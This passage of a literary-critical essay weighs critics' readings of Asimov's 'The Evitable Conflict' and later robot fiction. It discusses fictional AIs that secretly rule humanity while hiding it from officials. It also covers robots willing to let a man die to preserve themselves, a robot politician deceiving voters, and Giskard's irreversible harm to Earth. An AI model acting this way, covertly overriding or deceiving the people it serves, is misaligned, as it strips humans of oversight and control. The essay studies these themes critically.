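Käkelä noticed that people in these stories resent being managed, but that Asimov seldom responds by calling for democracy. More often, the characters conclude that the guardians must stay hidden, and a second, better hidden group may then turn out to control the first. "The Evitable Conflict" follows this pattern closely. Byerley plans to suppress the Society for Humanity, but Calvin tells him that the Machines have already been dealing with it without informing him.

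This is a problem for Beauchamp's use of the Frankenstein complex. If Asimov's human guardians rule in much the same way, the danger is paternalism, whether by machines or by people. Beauchamp's own examples suggest as much, since the Grand Inquisitor and Mustapha Mond are men. The Machines do add one difficulty, because Silver says that no human could check their work, whereas people can hope to understand and replace a human elite.

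Käkelä judged Asimov's purpose less harshly than Beauchamp did. He saw in Asimov's work both cynicism about existing society and hope that mankind might one day know enough to avoid its old mistakes and reach a lasting peace. But he argued that an engineer's enjoyment in solving a problem sometimes "seems to overshadow all ethical considerations," and that Asimov therefore risks losing sight of the people the guardians steer.

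Donald Palumbo placed the Machines in a series of robots that overcome their programming. In *Reiterated Plots and Themes in the Robot Novels* (2000), he traced the Machines' reasoning to "Evidence." In that story, Calvin imagines a robot that finds a madman about to set fire to a house with people inside. She says the First Law would require the robot to kill him if it had no other way to save them, though it would need psychotherapy afterward. Palumbo argued that the Machines use the same logic to justify undermining their opponents.

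The madman example helps Beauchamp because it shows Calvin accepting a killing under the First Law before the Machines change anything. But the madman is about to kill people, while the members of the Society for Humanity are only disobeying economic advice. Palumbo's account makes the development that Beauchamp called technology out of control look more like growing up. He said that in the later robot novels, human heroes succeed by overcoming their phobias and prejudices, just as robot heroes overcome their programming.

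### Who should judge

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, a consultant writing for computer professionals, read the stories as thought experiments and asked whether they vindicate the Laws. One difficulty he found is that no robot can apply the Laws without judgment, because almost anything it does puts somebody at some risk. Even Robbie, in Asimov's first robot story, knocks the breath out of the little girl when he snatches her from the path of a tractor.

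On this view, robots had always weighed one harm against another, and the Machines merely do it on a larger scale. But Robbie hurts a child slightly to save that same child, while the Machines harm Vrasayana and Villafranca to benefit everyone else, which is the step Beauchamp objected to.

Clarke also used "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" to show how much depends on a robot's definition of a human being. A reviewer at the fan site Asimov Reviews called it a very important robot story for the same reason, but did not care for it, possibly because of "the vaguely anti-robot feeling of the ending." Asimov's admirers, then, can also sense the menace that Beauchamp found in the story.

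Other critics, including Maxine Moore, questioned whether people had much freedom to lose. In *Asimov, Calvin, and Moses* (1976), Moore compared the robots' programming to human conditioning and said that both leave only "an illusion of free will." This resembles Calvin's reply to Byerley that mankind never really had a say in its future. Moore wrote before Beauchamp, who did not answer her. He could have pointed out that a person constrained by climate and economics is still in a different position from one whom a planner deliberately outmaneuvers.

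*Judgement after Automation* (2024), an article on four other Asimov works, rejects the idea that judgment must belong either to people or to machines. It argues that people judge new cases within systems that include both, and that the politics of building and maintaining such systems matters more than anxiety about machines challenging human superiority. By that standard the Machines would still be open to criticism, since nobody outside them can revise the system.

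Some readers think Asimov took no side. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007), Robert Geraci wrote that people in *I, Robot* both crave the safety robots offer and fear them. An essay in the March 2026 issue of Deseret Magazine, also published by Deseret News, said the Machines decide that to protect humans, "they must take control of humanity themselves." It compared this to people now giving up a little control at each step in exchange for convenience. According to the essay, Asimov ends with Calvin calling the Machines' rule wonderful and Byerley calling it horrible, and leaves readers to decide. The story has one more sentence after that exchange, about the fire going out, and Beauchamp relied on it when he argued that Asimov had felt the loss himself.

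## Where the readings part, checked against the stories

Beauchamp wanted readers to trust Asimov's stories over Asimov's explanations of them. The stories support him on some points but not others. He also left out important words in two places.

### Does the First Law imply hostile robots?

Beauchamp thought the First Law must be either unnecessary or a restraint on robots inclined to hurt people. He overlooked the possibility that a robot that works out for itself how to carry out an order can do harm without wishing to. If someone tells it to clear a road, it needs to know what to do about a man lying there. Its makers cannot list every such case in advance, so a general-purpose robot needs a general rule against harming people.

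Asimov thought of the Laws as safeguards like those people build into other things. EBSCO, a library database company, mentions steam engines among his examples. A steam engine's safety valve is there because the engine can explode, which doesn't imply any intent. Clarke likewise described the Laws as a way to cope with robots' "potential" to harm people, which requires no motive.

Calvin supplies a motive in "Little Lost Robot" when she says that robots resent their inferior masters. The context makes her speech a little less decisive than Beauchamp thought. Bogert has just said that removing the First Law would mean "complete instability" in the equations for a robot's brain, and Calvin presents her remarks as a translation of this into "crude psychological thought," so she might be speaking loosely. But she repeats the claim later, and the runaway robot's own words support it. As it closes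 in on her, it calls itself powerful and intelligent and complains that a mere master, weak and slow, has found it.

The other eleven modified robots have the same half of the First Law but behave nothing like this. Bogert finds them "above normal in friendliness if anything." They are proud of what they know and laugh good-naturedly at the gaps in his knowledge. In nine months none of them has hurt anybody. The runaway differs from them because a physicist has verbally abused it and given it an order it can obey only by outwitting everyone on the base. Calvin considers the other eleven potentially unbalanced and insists that they be destroyed, so readers never learn whether they would have turned against people too.

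Calvin's statements about robots are also inconsistent. In "Evidence" she tells Byerley that robots are "essentially decent" and compares the Three Laws to ordinary ethics, since a good person also protects others, defers to proper authority and tries to stay alive. If the Laws describe how a good person behaves, they need not imply that robots have bad impulses to restrain. Beauchamp could have replied that people have moral rules because they are tempted to break them.

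A story about a robot with no First Law would settle the question, but *I, Robot* does not contain one. The nearest case is "Sally" (1953), a story about self-driving cars with robot brains. Asimov admitted in 1982 that it seems to have no hint of the Three Laws and "more than a hint of Robot-as-Menace." The cars are fond of the old man who looks after them, and they kill a crook who tries to steal them. They are more dangerous than Asimov's 1964 introduction would suggest, but much less dangerous than the robot Calvin predicts, which would kill the first person to give it an order if it lacked the First Law.

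Beauchamp's inference from the Law therefore fails, and his case for hostility depends mostly on Calvin's speech. His larger case does not depend on hostility, as another scene in "Little Lost Robot" shows. To find the runaway, Calvin drops a weight toward a man in a chair, with a force beam ready to knock it aside, and tells the robots they will die if they touch the electric cables between them and the man. She expects the First Law to make the sixty-two normal robots rush to their deaths, but none of them moves.

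The night before, one of the robots had argued that a robot destroyed on the way could not save the man, and that some other master might later come to harm without it. The rest found this reasonable. *Robots, Slaves in Isaac Asimov's Robot Stories* observes that the runaway acts as a member of a group of similar beings as well as in relation to the man who gave the order. The sixty-two other robots have the whole First Law and bear nobody ill will, yet they are prepared to let a man die so that they can be useful later. The Machines preserve themselves for much the same reason.

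### Are the Machines rulers or tools?

The officials in "The Evitable Conflict" do not feel ruled by the Machines. Mackenzie, who calls the Machine a tool, says that people still have to discover new data and devise new concepts, and that capable men are "still at a premium." Ngoma thinks his Region could manage without the Machine, though less well and less quickly. Byerley says that the Machine has no way to enforce obedience. This is the best evidence for the benign reading, because if people are free to ignore the Machine's advice, it does not rule them.

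Calvin answers that the Machine "cannot be disobeyed," because it allows for disobedience in advance. She adds that "no one can stop them," since the Machines have absolute control of the economy, which she calls the greatest of weapons. If she is right, the officials' testimony is worth very little, because the Machines would be hiding their rule from them.

One weakness of Calvin's theory is that it is hard to refute. A steel surplus and a late canal both count as deliberate management, and the Machine's refusal to explain itself counts as confirmation. Ching explains the errors in his Region more simply. He says the yeast industry has grown twentyfold and imperfections increase with complications. Calvin also says the Machine corrects for disobedience by learning an executive's habits from his earlier departures, but it should then have trouble with a man who disobeys for the first time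 or without any pattern.

Calvin predicts that Byerley will meet trouble at every turn if he tries to outlaw the Society for Humanity. This is the one prediction of hers that he could test, but the story ends before he can try. In the conversation that leads into the story, set five years later, Calvin no longer calls her theory a guess. She tells a journalist that in 2052 she found out "all the truth," and that the Machines "are running the world." Asimov therefore probably wanted readers to believe her. Beauchamp did, and wrote that she sees Byerley's mistake "immediately."

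Calvin gives two reasons for not calling the result subjugation, even if she is right about the facts, and Beauchamp answered neither. One is that the Machine "cannot harm a human being more than minimally," and may do even that only to save a greater number. Beauchamp wrote that the humanity version of the First Law opens the way to any horror. In Calvin's account, individuals keep some protection, although she does not explain how it would apply in the caste society she thinks the Machines might choose.

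However, some of the First Law's original protection is gone. In the later story "Feminine Intuition," Calvin explains that the Law covers any human being and that a robot "makes no distinction" between people. The Machines do distinguish between people when they move members of the Society out of their posts, so Beauchamp was right that the Law has changed.

Calvin gives her other reason when Byerley complains that mankind has lost its say in its future. She replies, "It never had any, really." Beauchamp quoted the exclamations that come immediately afterward, Byerley's "How horrible!" and Calvin's "how wonderful!", but left out her reply. It is a serious challenge to his reading because he found "a sense of irretrievable loss" in the story's ending, and if Calvin is right, mankind had no say to lose.

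Byerley's history of war, at the beginning of the story, gives some reason to doubt Calvin. The European empires fought over their colonies until nationalism spread, and then the rest of the world "decided it could exist quite comfortably" without those empires. Those people did have a say in their future, even if larger forces helped them. People who come to understand a climate or an economy can sometimes do something about it. Understanding that the Machines are in charge would not help in the same way, since Silver says that no human could check them and Calvin says that nobody can stop them.

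Whether the Machines took away people's freedom depends on what freedom means, so no further passage could settle it. If freedom is the power to bring about the future one chooses, Calvin may be right that mankind never had much of it. But when Beauchamp wrote of "the freedom to work out our own destinies," he assumed it meant something like not having to live by somebody else's plan. People lost that freedom when the Machines took over, however good the plan was.

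### Who speaks for freedom?

Beauchamp thought liberal readers must identify with the Society for Humanity. He relied on Byerley's description of its members as men who want to make up their own minds, "and not just to be told what is best." Beauchamp's quotation stops there, but Asimov's sentence ends "what is best for others." The Bantam edition also includes "for others," so the words are not unique to one printing.

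Without those words, Byerley would be describing a protest against paternalism, but they add a contrast between what is best for the members and what is best for other people. They make the members sound like men who are tired of hearing about anyone else's interests. This fits the rest of his speech, since he has just told Calvin that people who want the Machines gone hope to seize power for their own good, despite the harm to mankind. Stoddard similarly wrote that Asimov saw the fear of robots as ignorance and superstition, backed by the self-interest of the rich and powerful.

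The missing words make it harder to see the Society as what Beauchamp called "the saving remnant" of liberal values. He could still be right to object to how the Machines treat it, since selfish people have rights too. Byerley's account of the Society is also hostile, and nobody from the Society speaks in the story. The reader hears even Villafranca's protest from Ngoma, who does not believe it. Calvin says the Society grew out of the Fundamentalists, who had opposed robots partly as unfair competition for human workers, so its cause was not always that of factory owners. Asimov did not write a scene in which a member explains what he wants, which would do most to settle the matter.

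Byerley has a poor claim to speak for freedom. As a candidate in "Evidence," he cites his right to privacy when he refuses an X-ray that would show whether he is a robot, and he promises to "maintain the rights of others when elected." Yet as World Co-ordinator he plans to ban the Society openly and punish people for membership alone. The Machines act secretly and, if Calvin is right, do as little damage as they can. A reader could reasonably prefer the Machines to Byerley, though Beauchamp would have rejected both.

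The plan may be a robot's, since Calvin thinks Byerley was one. If he was, the robot who proposes to curb civil liberties also cries "How horrible!" when he hears that people no longer control their future.

### Beauchamp's mistakes about "Evidence"

Beauchamp missed this possibility because he misread "Evidence," the story that raises it. He made three mistakes in summarizing it:

- He wrote that Byerley breaks the Second Law by striking the heckler. Hitting a person would break the First.
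- He had a newspaper reporter suspect Byerley of being a robot. The accuser is Francis Quinn, a rival politician.
- He stated as fact that a robot had replaced Byerley and that the heckler was a robot too. Asimov leaves both in doubt. Calvin tells the journalist only that she thinks Byerley was one, and that he had himself atomized when he died, so nobody can ever prove it.

Beauchamp's errors about the Law and the accuser don't affect his thesis. But his certainty about Byerley led him to call Asimov "disconcertingly inconsistent" when Byerley appeared to be human in the next story, which was unfair because Asimov had kept the question open. The mistake also made Beauchamp miss a good argument. If Calvin is right that Byerley is a robot, the head of the world government in "The Evitable Conflict" is a robot who has concealed it from the voters, and robots hold the highest political office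 and control the economy.

Beauchamp also shortened Calvin's praise of a robot as a civil executive. He marked this cut with an ellipsis, but it removed an important sentence. In it, Calvin says that such a robot would leave office after "a decent term," even if it were immortal, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them.

The sentence helps both sides. The robot ruler Calvin praises would give up power, which a tyrant would hardly do. But it would leave to keep its secret, so its kindness would depend on deceiving the people it governed. Her argument also doesn't apply to the Machines, which serve no term, and by the end of the next story she is calling them "inevitable." Beauchamp could have used the full quotation to show how much Calvin had given up between the two stories.

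### The fire and the later stories

Beauchamp's claim that Asimov himself felt the loss depends on the fire that goes out after Calvin's last words to Byerley. The fire is dying well before she explains anything. After the interview with Mackenzie, Asimov calls it weary and says it "sputtered its reluctant way to death." At that point Byerley fears the Machines are failing, so the dying fire cannot yet stand for their triumph. Asimov does not put the fire out until Calvin has called the Machines inevitable, which gives Beauchamp some support. But the loss is not obviously "irretrievable," as Beauchamp thought it was, since the button that clears away the ashes also brings in fresh wood, and Byerley can light another fire.

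After the smoke, Calvin gets up and tells the journalist that robots now "stand between mankind and destruction." She says that her life is over and that he will see what comes next, and he reports that she has since died. Her praise is therefore the book's last comment on the robots, but Asimov leaves the future open, so it need not be his final verdict on the Machines. The later stories are better evidence of what he thought the Machines' principle might lead to.

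According to TV Tropes' page on "That Thou Art Mindful of Him," the Machines have solved Earth's ecological crises by the time of the story, but people are more opposed to robots than ever. The Machines are apparently gone. They seem to have decided that people would come to depend on them, that this dependence would be a harm under the First Law, and that they should therefore end their own rule.

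If the Machines stepped down for humanity's good, Calvin was wrong to call them inevitable, and the benign reading gains its strongest evidence, since tyrants rarely give up power for the good of their subjects. Their departure would still not satisfy Beauchamp's test, because the Machines would have chosen when to leave, as they had chosen everything else. Asimov also disclosed this in a story that ends with two robots planning to dominate mankind, so he can hardly have meant it to reassure anyone for long.

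Asimov returned to the Machines' principle in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Its main robots, Daneel and Giskard, once worked with the long-dead human detective Elijah Baley. Palumbo traced Daneel's path to the new rule, the Zeroth Law, back to his friendship with Baley. Because of it, Daneel tries to think as a man would and begins to wonder what a robot would be like if it were "utterly without Laws as humans are." Calvin had only inferred such a rule from the Machines' behavior, but in the novel the robots work it out themselves and argue about whether they can act on it.

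Daneel and Giskard need the Zeroth Law to deal with Amadiro, who is plotting to destroy Earth from a base at Three Mile Island. Daneel tells an Earth official that they are acting on Baley's instructions and not on their own initiative. Two centuries earlier, Baley had ordered Giskard to protect Earth when the crisis came. This partly answers one of Beauchamp's objections to the Machines, that they reinterpreted their Law without asking anybody. But Baley is dead and cannot withdraw or amend his order, and he never gave Daneel the Zeroth Law. Palumbo himself called Baley's influence a "dead hand" that shaped mankind's future for the next twenty thousand years.

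Giskard stops Amadiro but allows a slow version of the plot, which will eventually make Earth too radioactive to live on. He believes this will push people to settle the galaxy, but he cannot be sure, and the conflict destroys his brain. Calvin had promised that the Machines could do no more than minimal harm to any person, and Giskard does far more harm than that by taking away the home of everyone on Earth. Asimov's novel comes much closer than "The Evitable Conflict" to Beauchamp's warning about serving an abstract humanity, and Asimov plainly knew that the decision was terrible.

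Daneel survives and watches over the galaxy for some twenty thousand years. The blog essay *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012) describes how Daneel tries to overcome the vagueness of "humanity." He secretly works to turn mankind into a single, telepathically linked organism, so that the common good becomes concrete enough for a robot to serve. Its members would value the whole more than themselves, as robots under the Three Laws value people more than themselves. This would remove Beauchamp's objection that humanity is an abstraction, but only by making people resemble robots.
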